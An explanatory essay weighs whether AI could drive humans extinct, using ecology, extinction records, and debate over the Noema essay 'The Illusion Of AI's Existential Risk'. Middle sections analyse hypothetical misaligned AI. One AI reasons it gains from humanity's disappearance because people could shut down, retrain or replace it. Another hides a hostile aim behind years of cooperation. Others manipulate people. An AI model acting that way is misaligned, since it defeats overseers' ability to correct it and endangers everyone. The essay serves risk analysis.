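# Could AI Cause Human Extinction Through Resource Competition, Predation or Environmental Change?

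## How does one species drive another to extinction?

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, either acting alone or used by people, reached a wide public in May 2023. That month the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement placing the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A number of leading AI researchers signed it. One common argument for worrying is that humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, so an AI more intelligent than humans might wipe out humans.

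In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, wrote that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering the climate or habitat until it can no longer live there. They argued that current AI can't take any of these routes. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the routes work among living things and how often each has caused extinction.

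The AI in these arguments is usually a misaligned superintelligence, meaning it is better than humans at almost every cognitive task and pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. In a takeover, one or more AIs gain power that people can no longer take back, though this need not kill anyone.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between very different outcomes that public debate often conflates. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Civilisational collapse is a large and persistent decline in the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that sustain global society. People survive it, and may or may not rebuild. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the future, which can happen even if the population is large, healthy and even prosperous.

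A war that killed seven billion people would leave roughly as many people alive as there were in the mid-nineteenth century, so evidence that AI could cause mass death is not evidence that it could cause extinction. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction therefore has to identify something that would keep killing after governments, markets and power grids had failed, and that would reach people in remote places who never depended much on any of them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and that concluding it will die out requires further assumptions about biology and the technology that remains.

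### Competition for resources

Two populations compete when both need something and there is not enough of it for both. The standard model carries the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on such equations separately between the world wars:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. Each r is the rate at which a species multiplies when it has plenty of room. Each K is a carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment supports without the competitor. α₁₂ measures how much of species 1's room one individual of species 2 takes up, and α₂₁ measures the reverse.

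Suppose K₁ = 10 and K₂ = 20, in thousands, with α₁₂ = 0.8 and α₂₁ = 0.5, and both species start at 5. Species 1 has room for 10 − 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 more unit, so it grows at first. Species 2 has room for 20 − 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 more and, if the two breed equally fast, grows about six times as quickly. As species 2 multiplies, it uses up the room left for species 1, which stops growing and then shrinks. Species 2 settles at 20, where it takes up 0.8 × 20 = 16 units of room in an environment that can hold only 10 of species 1. The bracket in the first equation is then negative however few of species 1 remain, so their number falls towards zero. Species 1 cannot eliminate species 2 in the same way, because a full population of species 1 would take up only 0.5 × 10 = 5 of species 2's 20 units, leaving enough room for species 2 to grow back from a handful.

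Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. In general, species 1 disappears, whatever the starting numbers, when K₁ < α₁₂K₂ and K₂ > α₂₁K₁. The breeding rates (r) are not part of this condition, so they affect how long exclusion takes but not which species survives. Intelligence is not part of it either, and matters only if it raises a species' carrying capacity or lets that species take more of what the other needs.

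Less overlap can prevent extinction. If α₁₂ is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the two species coexist indefinitely, with species 1 much reduced at 2,500 and species 2 at 18,750. The model also assumes that the two species meet everywhere. If species 2 cannot live in one fifth of the range, species 1 keeps a population of around 2,000 there indefinitely. One species therefore excludes the other only if they share a resource that limits both populations, one uses it heavily enough, and the other has no refuge.

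Refuges matter a great deal in practice. New Zealand's Pacific rats are one of the better candidates in recorded history for a species excluded by its competitors. They had been the only rodents there for 600 years when, according to the review *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand*, they vanished from most of the North Island in the 1850s and from most of the South Island in the 1890s, as Norway rats and house mice from European ships spread. Yet remnants survive in Fiordland, in the far south-west, and on islands as small as five hectares. It is also unclear whether competition caused the decline. The European rats may have preyed on Pacific rats as well as competing with them for food, and Pacific, Norway and ship rats live side by side elsewhere in the Pacific.

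The modelling study *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* found that an introduced competitor can eventually eliminate similar native species from an area if it has escaped its natural enemies and people keep introducing more of it. The relative numbers of the species shift gradually before any are lost, and losses are most likely where the environment is also changing for other reasons. The ecologist Mark Davis reviewed theory and data in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) and concluded that, globally, competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction compared with habitat loss and predation.

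### Predation

In the twentieth century people released the rosy wolfsnail, a carnivorous snail, on several Pacific islands to control another pest, the giant African land snail, but it ate the native snails instead. *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) counts 51 species of the family Partulidae lost in less than ten years. The ecologist Dov Sax gave The New York Times (2008) an explanation for the contrast with New Zealand's rats: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." To drive a species extinct, a competitor has to be better at using the resource everywhere the species lives, while a predator only has to reach those places.

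Predators rarely drive their prey to extinction without human involvement. Tim Blackburn, an invasion biologist quoted in Live Science's *Can nonhuman animals drive other animals to extinction?*, knows of no natural invasion in which one species ate another to extinction. Animals that spread unaided mostly move to neighbouring areas, where the prey already knows how to respond to similar predators. A predator that lives on one kind of prey also starves when that prey runs out. These limits fail when the predator has other food and people carry it across an ocean to prey that have never met anything like it. Both happened with the Stephens Island wren, a New Zealand bird that cats helped to exterminate by 1895.

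Humans are the extreme case of a predator that has other food sources. Passenger pigeons flew over North America in flocks of hundreds of millions, perhaps billions. Commercial hunting began in the nineteenth century, and the species was extinct by 1914.

Human hunting may also have caused a much older and larger loss. Over roughly the past 50,000 years, most of the world's biggest land animals disappeared, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing a tonne or more, of which 11 survived to the year 1000. They attribute the losses mainly to humans. Small animals and plants were almost unaffected, which fits hunting better than climate change, and the dates of the losses differ between continents. Diverse communities of large animals had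 also been normal for at least 30 million years before the extinctions.

Hunters could have driven large mammals extinct without intending to or even noticing, because large mammals breed slowly. Suppose a population can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters kill 4% a year. If the hunters live mostly on other food, they can keep killing that share even as the animals grow scarce. The population then shrinks by 1% a year, which is too slow for any one generation of hunters to see a dramatic change, but reduces 100,000 animals to one in about 1,150 years.

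Not everyone accepts this reading. The essay *Destructive by nature?* cites two recent modelling studies that reached opposite conclusions, one blaming climate and the other people, and notes that archaeological sites with remains of these animals are rare. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) still calls the evidence for South America inconclusive. The size pattern is strong evidence that humans played a role, but it cannot show how much of that role was hunting and how much was other activity, such as burning vegetation.

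Disease is most similar to this route because a pathogen also lives off its victims. According to a ranking cited by Peh and Bird, the chytrid fungus that infects amphibians threatens more species worldwide than any other invader.

### Environmental change

A species can also drive another to extinction by changing its environment, without attacking it or competing with it for resources. One example is the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago. Richards and colleagues cite it as a likely cause of a mass extinction that removed about three-quarters of all species, including many that were presumably more intelligent than plants. In one widely discussed mechanism, plants grew larger and their roots broke up rock, rivers carried the released nutrients to the sea, algae bloomed, and the decay of the algae used up the oxygen in the water. Plants also drew carbon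 dioxide from the air, which would have cooled the climate. This is only a loose example of one species killing another, because it involved whole groups of organisms over millions of years. Geologists have also proposed other causes, including volcanic eruptions.

Habitat loss is a modern and much better documented way for one species to drive another to extinction. It requires no hostility, since a farmer who drains a marsh can kill the frogs in it without meaning to harm them. Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona analysed 912 plant and animal species that went extinct in the past 500 years and found that habitat loss was the most important cause on continents (Stolte, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, 2025). Three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in rivers and lakes (Mongabay, *A slowdown, not salvation*, 2025),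 where fish have nowhere else to go if their river is dammed.

Climate change has contributed much less so far. Saban and Wiens found no sign that extinctions from it had increased over the last 200 years, though Wiens warned that past extinctions are a poor guide to present threats.

### How often each route is to blame

Nobody has a complete count of the extinctions caused by resource competition, by predation and by environmental change. Databases sort extinctions under headings such as "invasive species" or "agriculture", which can each cover more than one of these causes. An invasive goat, for example, competes with native grazers, eats native plants and strips the soil. The cause of most extinctions is also uncertain.

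The counts also depend on what qualifies as a cause. Doherty, Glen and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss*, found that introduced predators contributed to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, 58% of modern extinctions in those groups. Feral cats contributed to 63 extinctions and rodents to 75, according to *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, an article in The Conversation by members of the same team. Peh and Bird examined 981 animal and plant extinctions and found that invasive species were the only cause of 9%. In another 13% invasive species acted together with other causes, most often hunting or logging, and in a further 13% they were a likely or possible contributor. Invasive species played no part in the other 66%. These figures are compatible with Doherty's because they cover many more kinds of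 organism and count extinctions caused solely by invasive species separately from those with several causes.

The sources agree that predation is more likely than competition to drive a species extinct. Sax and Gaines examined documented vertebrate extinctions linked to invaders and found that predators were responsible for four-fifths of them. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* also judges alien predators far more likely than alien competitors to cause extinctions. Plants provide the clearest evidence. Nearly a fifth of North America's vascular plants are naturalised exotics, but Peh and Bird report little or no sign that any native species has died out as a result.

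Competition may cause extinctions slowly. Trees live for centuries and seeds can wait in the soil, so some native plants may be dying out without anyone being able to tell. Even the familiar cases of extinction by predators are disputed. Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since 1788, and in 2025 Wallach and Lundgren found no compelling evidence that cats and foxes were primary causes. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* rebuts them in detail and argues, from several lines of evidence, that the two predators account for most of the losses. Still, the dispute suggests that researchers can rarely isolate a single cause of extinction, since they disagree even about recent losses of well-studied mammals.

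There is less dispute about where extinctions happen. About 20% of plant and animal species live only on islands, yet islands account for 76% of the extinct genera (groups of related species) in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. Island species have small ranges, few defences against newcomers, and no populations elsewhere.

### Why humans are hard to finish off

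Humans have few of the traits that make island birds vulnerable to extinction. More than eight billion people live across every continent and thousands of islands, in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic. They eat almost anything and can change what they eat within a season. They also notice when something is killing them, tell each other about it, and move, hide, fight back or invent a remedy. Anything that drove humans extinct would have to work in all these places and keep working while people responded.

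A large population protects a species less than it seems to, as the extinction of the passenger pigeon shows. The pigeons gathered in enormous flocks, which made them easy to shoot, and they could not work out what was happening. Humans are probably protected more by their dispersal and ingenuity than by their population of eight billion. Much of that population depends on industrial farming and long supply chains, so a failure of those systems could kill a very large share of it, leaving the people who depended on them least.

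Biologists use the term minimum viable population for the smallest group likely to survive and reproduce over the long term. Below that size, inbreeding, a run of bad harvests or a chance imbalance of sons and daughters can wipe out the survivors of a catastrophe. An old rule of thumb in conservation is that a population needs 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long run. For humans, published estimates run from about 100 people to about 40,000, and even the highest is only about one in 200,000 of the people now alive. Many of these estimates come from studies of space settlement. The low ones assume a well-equipped group that plans its births carefully, while the high ones allow for random loss of genetic variety and for a disaster along the way. Survivors of a catastrophe on Earth would have neither the equipment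 nor the planning, which suggests they would need numbers in the upper part of the range. They would also need to be near enough to find one another.

### Where the analogy breaks down

AI is not a species, and it is hard to say what N would represent in equations for it. N could be the number of program copies, chips or data centres, which multiply at very different speeds. Software can be copied in moments, while a data centre takes months or years to build. The carrying capacity for rats depends on the food and shelter an island offers, but for AI it currently depends on how much hardware and electricity people choose to supply. The overlap in resource use between AI and humans depends on laws, prices and engineering rather than being fixed by biology, because these all affect how much land, water and power a data centre takes from anyone else.

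Predators usually kill for food, but a dead human would supply an AI with nothing it runs on, so an AI lacks the usual reason for predation. It also lacks the usual limit on predation, because it would not starve when prey became scarce. AI does depend on people for power, chips and repairs, but people could engineer that dependence away.

The largest difference between AI and an invasive species is that AI's supposed victims build it. Partula snails did not bring the predatory wolfsnail to their islands and could not remove it, whereas people decide where AI runs and what machinery it controls, and can reverse those decisions. But an invasive species normally has to cross an ocean, while people install AI wherever it is useful, including places that might otherwise have served as refuges. Ecology also offers little evidence about an opponent that studies its target's defences and changes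 its methods when the first ones fail. Humans are the only known hunters that do this, and nearly all the species they wiped out were animals that could not reason about what was happening to them. Neanderthals are a possible exception, but researchers still disagree about why they disappeared.

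## Why do some researchers say AI cannot take any of the three routes?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* appeared in Noema magazine in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They objected mainly to the statement's call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They think that governments and researchers can attend to only a few problems at once, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from surveillance, disinformation, biased decision-making and the military misuse of AI. They call extinction from AI extremely unlikely but "not an impossibility", and they support some research on it.

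They doubt that anyone has clearly defined superintelligence, but they assume for the sake of argument that it could exist and ask what it would still lack, so their argument does not depend on AI staying weak. Other sceptics rely on the limits of existing models. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", nobody had seen an AI improve itself in a sustained way. AI progress in 2026 has made much of El Louadi's evidence outdated, as tends to happen with evidence about current models, but an argument about power stations and chip factories should stay relevant for longer.

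### The premises

Richards and colleagues start by denying that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Devonian plants, for example, probably wiped out many animals more intelligent than they were. They also deny that species form a hierarchy with one at the top. Biologists mostly use "dominance" to describe relations between members of the same species, whereas different species depend on one another and often evolve to cooperate. If that is right, an AI's greater intelligence would not be enough to show that people were doomed. They would be in danger only if the AI could outcompete them for resources, hunt them or ruin their environment.

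On resources, they point out that AI cannot maintain itself without people, who supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. They concede that if mining, shipping, power-plant construction, chip-making, data-centre building, cable-laying and the logistics connecting them all ran without people, then "perhaps" a superintelligent AI could decide that people were superfluous and kill them. They consider such an economy a long way off, partly because they expect robotics to advance much more slowly than software. Until it exists, they expect mutualism, in which two populations each gain from the other's survival. They write that people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people, and that a superintelligence would presumably see this and try to preserve humanity.

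On predation, they say that AI cannot physically hunt anyone. They concede that a superintelligent AI could in theory kill large numbers of people if it autonomously controlled weapons of mass destruction. They write that everyone should be "ringing alarm bells" if governments were building autonomous weapons (ones that select and attack targets without further human action) with that kind of power. The danger would not require superintelligence, because a flawed AI in a nuclear strike system could kill millions by malfunctioning.

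On environmental change, Richards and colleagues treated AI's effect on the climate as a human decision, noting that people build the data centres. They also expected AI to become more efficient. In 2023, training and running AI produced a tiny share of computing's emissions, while construction and transport together produced more than a third of the world's carbon emissions.

People would therefore have to take many steps to bring about each of the dangerous conditions. Richards and colleagues call these steps checkpoints, and infer that people will know in advance if extinction is becoming a realistic prospect.

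### "As it stands" and "cannot"

The essay first states that "none of these three cases apply to AI as it stands", then concludes that "AI acting on its own cannot induce human extinction" by any route that has wiped out a species before. The first statement describes AI in 2023, while the second sounds like a claim about what is possible at all. Something that is impossible now may become possible if people choose to develop it. In 1940 no country could destroy a city with a single bomb, but by 1945 one country could because it had decided to build the bomb.

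The phrase "acting on its own" suggests a better reading: AI cannot cause extinction unless people first do certain things. On this reading, AI could take each route only if a particular set of human choices and technical facts, called a configuration, were in place. This claim is weaker than "cannot" but more useful, because people can check how much of a configuration already exists. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the assumptions behind claims of existential risk and recommends a similar change of focus. It urges researchers to look less at the worst possible consequences and more at how people embed AI in society, since any AI future has to start from there.

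The premise about intelligence is also limited. Devonian plants show that a species can exterminate others without being intelligent, but not that intelligence is no help. Humans, who are far more intelligent than other species, have exterminated many animal species. The plant example also implies that an AI would not have to be superintelligent to be deadly.

The authors' tests also cover only part of each route as they define it. They test predation by asking whether AI can hunt, but a pathogen kills without chasing anyone. They test environmental change by asking about carbon emissions, which are only one way of making a habitat unlivable. They test competition by asking whether people supply AI with resources, but the people who supply it may not be the ones who go without. A landowner who sells water to a data centre is cooperating with it, but a farmer downstream may still lose a crop.

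The researchers acknowledge that a superintelligent AI might get around these limits by manipulating people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They answer that society should teach people to recognise manipulation and develop software against it, as it does with phishing emails. That is sensible advice for today's scams but a weak defence against the superintelligence they assume, which would presumably be better than people at persuasion too. This weakness affects all three routes, because human checks work only if the people responsible for them can still decide independently.

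### Would an AI protect the people it depends on?

Dependence on people would restrain an AI only if the AI valued its own continuation, or needed to continue for the sake of something else it valued. It would also have to plan far enough ahead to see what would happen after people were gone, and judge its dependence correctly. A superintelligence would probably be good at planning and judging. Whether it cared about continuing would depend on its goals, and Richards and colleagues offer no reason to expect any particular goals. A less capable AI might not meet any of the three conditions.

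Even intelligent beings that want to survive can damage what keeps them alive. Agüera y Arcas gives an example himself in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). Humans depend on a stable climate and are intelligent enough to understand that they are disrupting it and to predict that the disruption will get worse, but they have not taken the obvious steps to stop. Many AIs with separate owners and goals might also struggle to act together to preserve people, however well each of them understood the problem.

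An AI that depends completely on people could still destroy them and then fail itself. For example, an army might give an AI the task of ending an enemy's ability to fight, and the AI might release an engineered pathogen that spreads to every country. Power stations would stop as their operators died, and the AI would stop with them. Its dependence on people would not prevent this if it had no goal beyond the war, or if it wrongly predicted that the pathogen would stay within one country.

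Dependence limits how such an AI could cause extinction. The killing would have to finish before the AI stopped working, or continue without it. An AI that sent drones after people one at a time would probably run out of electricity and spare parts while many remote communities were still alive. Something that spread by itself, or that ruined harvests everywhere for years, would not need the AI to keep running. This case is a serious objection to the idea that dependence prevents mass death, but it threatens extinction only if such a means exists and can reach everyone.

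The mutualism argument is harder to apply to an AI that waits until it needs nobody. Suppose an AI cares only about continuing to run with its present goals. It gains from people's disappearance only if it is more likely to continue this way without them. At present it would have almost no chance of doing so, so an AI that reasoned this way would want people to live. Automation raises that chance. The AI's chance of continuing while people remain is also less than certain, because they can switch it off, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. An AI could therefore reach a point where it would gain from their disappearance.

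If *r* is 0.5, the AI would have a reason to get rid of people once *q* passed 0.5. If an attempt had an 80% chance of working, and the AI would be shut down if it failed, the threshold would rise to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. In both cases, the AI would have a reason to act before it was certain that it could get its power, chips, machines and repairs without human work. The threshold is lower when people are more likely to shut the AI down, so the human control that makes checkpoints possible would also give this kind of AI a reason to act sooner.

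Until then it would have every reason to be helpful, especially in automating industry, so people could not tell from decades of good cooperation whether it was waiting or was content to live alongside them. But waiting would also be risky for the AI. It would have to keep the same hostile aim through years of retraining, hide it from people looking for it, and avoid being replaced by newer systems with other goals. This case requires an AI with unusually stable long-term goals, which the case of the military AI does not.

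### Mutualism when one side can replace the other

The equations for competition can also describe mutualism, if the overlap terms are negative. Let N₁ be the number of people and N₂ the amount of AI hardware in operation, both in arbitrary units. The room left for AI to grow is

K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁

where K₂ is the amount of AI that could run without people. Suppose K₂ is only 1 and α₂₁ is −1.9, so that each unit of people adds room for 1.9 units of AI. With 10 units of people, AI settles at 1 + 19 = 20. Without people it would shrink to 1. Now suppose automation raises K₂ to 20 and brings α₂₁ to zero. AI still settles at 20, but it would stay at 20 if everyone died. People have not become any less skilled or any less useful to one another. The mutualism ended because machines could do what people used to do for AI.

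The essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) defends mutualism more fully than the Noema piece does. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents, which are easier to catch. Humans could exterminate bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. A powerful AI might likewise find people worth keeping, or might keep them in case they become useful later. The essay also predicts that AI would avoid or ignore people in many cases where it has no use for them.

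The bee example depends on pollination being hard to replace, as the essay acknowledges. Farmers with cheap mechanical pollinators would have one less reason to protect bees. Earlier in 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had argued more generally, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that returning favours makes sense for AIs only as long as humans can benefit them. He notes that people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return. He adds that a group of humans and AIs would lose out to a group of AIs alone unless the humans contributed something.

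Hendrycks's argument shows that mutualism is unstable once one side can replace the other, but not that the stronger side would then kill the weaker. People seldom cooperate with ravens but have not exterminated them. When mutualism ends, people lose one protection, and whether they die depends on the AI's goals and on what else could stop it from killing them.

Mutualism could also fail partially or gradually. An AI that needed a million engineers and the farmers who fed them would have a reason to keep a few million people alive, which would prevent extinction but not the death of nearly everyone. As machines took over more of the work, the number of people it needed could fall below a minimum viable population. The people it kept might not be free. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* compares some forms of mutualism to domestication, which would leave people disempowered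 rather than extinct, and suggests that domesticated people might flourish. Agüera y Arcas's own book takes a more negative view of domestication in the case of chickens, saying that nobody considers battery hens big winners just because there are so many of them.

### Who has to spell out a pathway?

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, made a different objection in the week the Center for AI Safety published its statement. In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* (2023), he wrote that the signatories were serious scientists but had given no tangible account of how extinction might happen. The Center's website listed eight kinds of risk, including manipulation of the news and support for oppressive governments. He could see how weaponisation might lead to extinction, but he wanted even that explained, because the Center's main example was chemical weapons, which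 are already illegal. He saw no way the other risks could lead to extinction, and wrote that "the burden of spelling it out is on those who claim it".

The demand for a pathway is fair because extinction is such a specific outcome. It is also still necessary, because people in the field don't all mean extinction when they talk about AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that insiders still use "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, in different ways. Some mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters such as the collapse of civilisation. To describe a pathway, they have to say which outcome they mean. RAND, an American research organisation, has since drawn up four requirements for a pathway to extinction.

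A common reply is that nobody can predict how a more intelligent opponent will win. A novice playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. This is a good reply to anyone who demands the exact plan, but it does not show that a winning plan exists. Not even a grandmaster can checkmate a lone king with only a king and a knight. Whether an AI could obtain anything capable of killing every human depends on physics, biology and geography, which people can investigate without being able to outthink the AI.

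In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, argues that uncertainty about the future calls for precaution unless sceptics have good arguments for dismissing the danger. He and Cristianini are partly answering different questions. Someone who predicts extinction needs to explain how it would happen, while someone who asks for precautions needs to show only that extinction is likely enough to justify them. But the case for precaution still needs some evidence of a pathway, because otherwise it would apply equally to every imaginable disaster.

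Richards and colleagues think that worry about extinction from AI often works like Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for not believing is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outweigh every other concern. But extinction would matter even if the harm were finite. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which governments can weigh against other dangers. Richards and colleagues also infer that most AI researchers privately consider extinction a remote prospect, because these researchers keep working and do not want governments to control AI as tightly as nuclear weapons. But a researcher could take the risk seriously and still doubt that such controls would work, or expect a less careful person to take the job.

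### What the authors have said since

Richards has since compared the evidence about AI to climate science in the 1970s, when the data were not yet clear. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble climate science around 2000.

In his 2025 book, Agüera y Arcas cites the Noema essay and ranks the danger of a hostile superintelligence above that of an asteroid strike but far below that of nuclear war or climate change. He also strengthens the premise about dependence, arguing that AIs rely on people, wheat, cows and human culture even more than humans do. In December 2025 he told Julien Crockett, in *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), that fear of runaway AI reflects human psychology more than real danger. He said that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a kind of alien game-player, whereas developers got general AI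 to work by training it on large amounts of human language, which made it "very human, for good and for ill".

An AI's similarity to humans is only partly reassuring, because humans have exterminated many species. Agüera y Arcas's deeper reason for optimism is that intelligent beings do not pursue any single quantity without limit. He accepts that worry about extinction would be justified if they did. But the hunters who may have killed the last mammoths had varied human wants and were not maximising anything.

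Parts of the same book make the 2023 argument harder to defend. The Noema essay predicted that robotics would lag far behind, but Agüera y Arcas now expects AIs with robot bodies to take on a wide range of physical work "soon". He also retells a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford, in which aliens land on Earth and offer to work for nothing. Businesses that refuse to employ them go bankrupt, and countries that ban their labour fall behind countries that allow it. Ford meant it as a warning about unemployment, but it also describes a series of points at which everyone can see the chance to refuse, and any business or country that refuses alone loses out to its competitors.

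### What a checkpoint can do

A checkpoint is a point on the way to a configuration at which people could still refuse or reverse a step. Richards and colleagues expect checkpoints both to warn people that the danger is growing and to give them a chance to stop it, but a checkpoint may do only one of these. A government could secretly put an AI in charge of a weapon, leaving everyone else without a warning. Automation would be far more visible, but it would consist of thousands of ordinary business decisions, and no single automated mine or factory would make people dispensable.

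A checkpoint also needs someone watching who has the authority to refuse. That is in tension with these researchers' wish to avoid nuclear-style regulation and to keep extinction off the list of global priorities, though they do support keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They hope that work on present problems will keep the checkpoints guarded anyway. Even if checkpoints exist, whether people would stop at them depends on politics and competition.

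| Route | Human choice that would help open it | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Resource competition | Automating everything AI needs, from mines and power plants to chips and repairs | Each major step that removes people from a link in the supply chain |
| Predation | Giving AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction | Decisions to develop such weapons, or to let AI use them without human approval |
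| Environmental change | Expanding AI's energy use and infrastructure on a vast scale | Decisions to build and power more data centres |

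## Could AI keep itself running without people?

A self-sufficient AI economy would supply all its own power, chips, machines and repairs without human work. Richards and colleagues expect AI to need people until such an economy exists, so their argument about resources depends heavily on how far away that is.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests a test for whether AIs are self-sufficient. They would pass if, after every human suddenly dropped dead, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely using the factories and robots already in place. An AI clever enough to run a power station would still fail if it had no robots to do the work.

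The test also requires an AI to keep multiplying, which would take new mines, new power sources and eventually new technology, rather than just the repairs and replacements it would need to survive. Survival is the more relevant standard for extinction, because an AI that could survive without people would no longer need to keep them alive to protect itself.

### From the mine to the data centre

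The supply chain starts with mining and refining. Chips, cables and motors require copper, iron, rare-earth metals and very pure quartz, which come from mines on several continents. Driverless trucks have hauled ore at some Australian iron mines for more than a decade, but people maintain the trucks and extend the mines. Computers largely control refineries, but crews clear blockages and replace worn parts.

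Power stations and grids run on automatic controls from hour to hour, but they depend on people for repairs when a storm brings down a line or a transformer burns out. Buyers can wait years for a large transformer, so a self-sufficient AI would need transformer factories as well as repair crews.

Chip factories would probably be the hardest part of the supply chain for AI to run without people. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of processing steps over about three months. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns, and it relies on specialised makers of mirrors and lasers. Automatic carriers already move silicon wafers around modern chip factories, but people still tune, diagnose and repair the equipment, which is less predictable work.

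Data centres employ few people for their size, but they still need people to replace failed parts and keep the cooling running. Most of the ships, trains and trucks that connect these sites also have human crews.

Robots would have to do the work that people now do at each of these links. Other robots would have to repair and replace them, and those robots would need their own motors, gears, sensors and batteries. It may be impossible to separate the part of the economy that AI needs from the rest, since a factory that makes gears for robots also needs lubricants, cutting tools, roads and a roof.

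### Closure

In the summer of 1980, well before modern AI, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design and what the group called closure, roughly the share of its own needs that a system can supply. A factory with full closure can handle all the materials it is made of, generate enough energy in the right form, control every process involved, and make enough of each part fast enough.

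Giving a factory one missing capability tends to require others. A factory that cannot make bearings needs a bearing machine, which contains parts that the factory may not be able to make either. The list of parts it must make stops growing only if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. Suppose the list begins with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires half a new kind on average. The first round adds 500 kinds, the next adds 250, and the list ends at 2,000. If each part requires 0.9 of a new kind, the list ends at 10,000.

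People and machines together already make every machine in the human economy. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a self-replicating organism made up of both. The NASA group found no reason in principle why machines could not replicate themselves without people, but the size of the smallest machine economy that could support itself was unknown.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that closure of 90 to 96% was attainable for particular products. Engineers called the remaining 4 to 10%, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics, "vitamin parts" because a factory would need only small amounts of them but could not do without them. For AI, the vitamin part would be the chip. A system that made 96% of its own weight in girders, motors and cable, but no chips, would still depend on whoever made the chips.

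Making the last few per cent of a factory's materials can also take far more raw material than making the rest. The group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of itself. Making about 90% of its own materials took between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil. Making all of them took 45 kilograms for a simple factory built from 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements found in American industry. These quantities don't apply on Earth, where ores are much richer than lunar soil, but a machine economy here would also be easier to make self-sufficient if its designers avoided rare materials.

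### How long would AI last if everyone vanished?

If people disappeared and nothing replaced failed chips, the share still working after *t* years would be (1 − *f*)ᵗ, where *f* is the fraction of working chips that fails each year. At 5% a year, half would fail within about 14 years, and at 10%, within about 7. These rates are illustrative, since real ones depend on heat, workload and the chips' age.

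The power would fail long before the chips did. Grids have to match supply to demand from second to second, and an unattended fault can spread. Gas plants burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline, coal plants usually have some weeks of coal on site, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when they lose their connection to the grid. A data centre's backup generators typically hold a day or two of diesel. Most data centres would probably lose power within days or a few weeks, at most a hundredth of the time it would take for half their chips to fail. Some dams and solar farms might keep generating for months or years, but they would help only the data centres still connected to them.

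An AI that had prepared, with its own solar panels, batteries, spare parts and enough robots to maintain them, could keep some of its hardware running for decades. A small share of that hardware might be enough. At the failure rates above, 1% of the chips would still be working after 44 to 90 years, although old equipment usually fails faster than new. The AI could build an automated chip industry after people died, as long as it had enough robots and supplies to do so before its chips ran out.

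It is uncertain whether AI could keep itself running without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would take decades to restart the factories. An AI might learn faster than people, but its robots would be wearing out in the meantime and it would have no outside suppliers.

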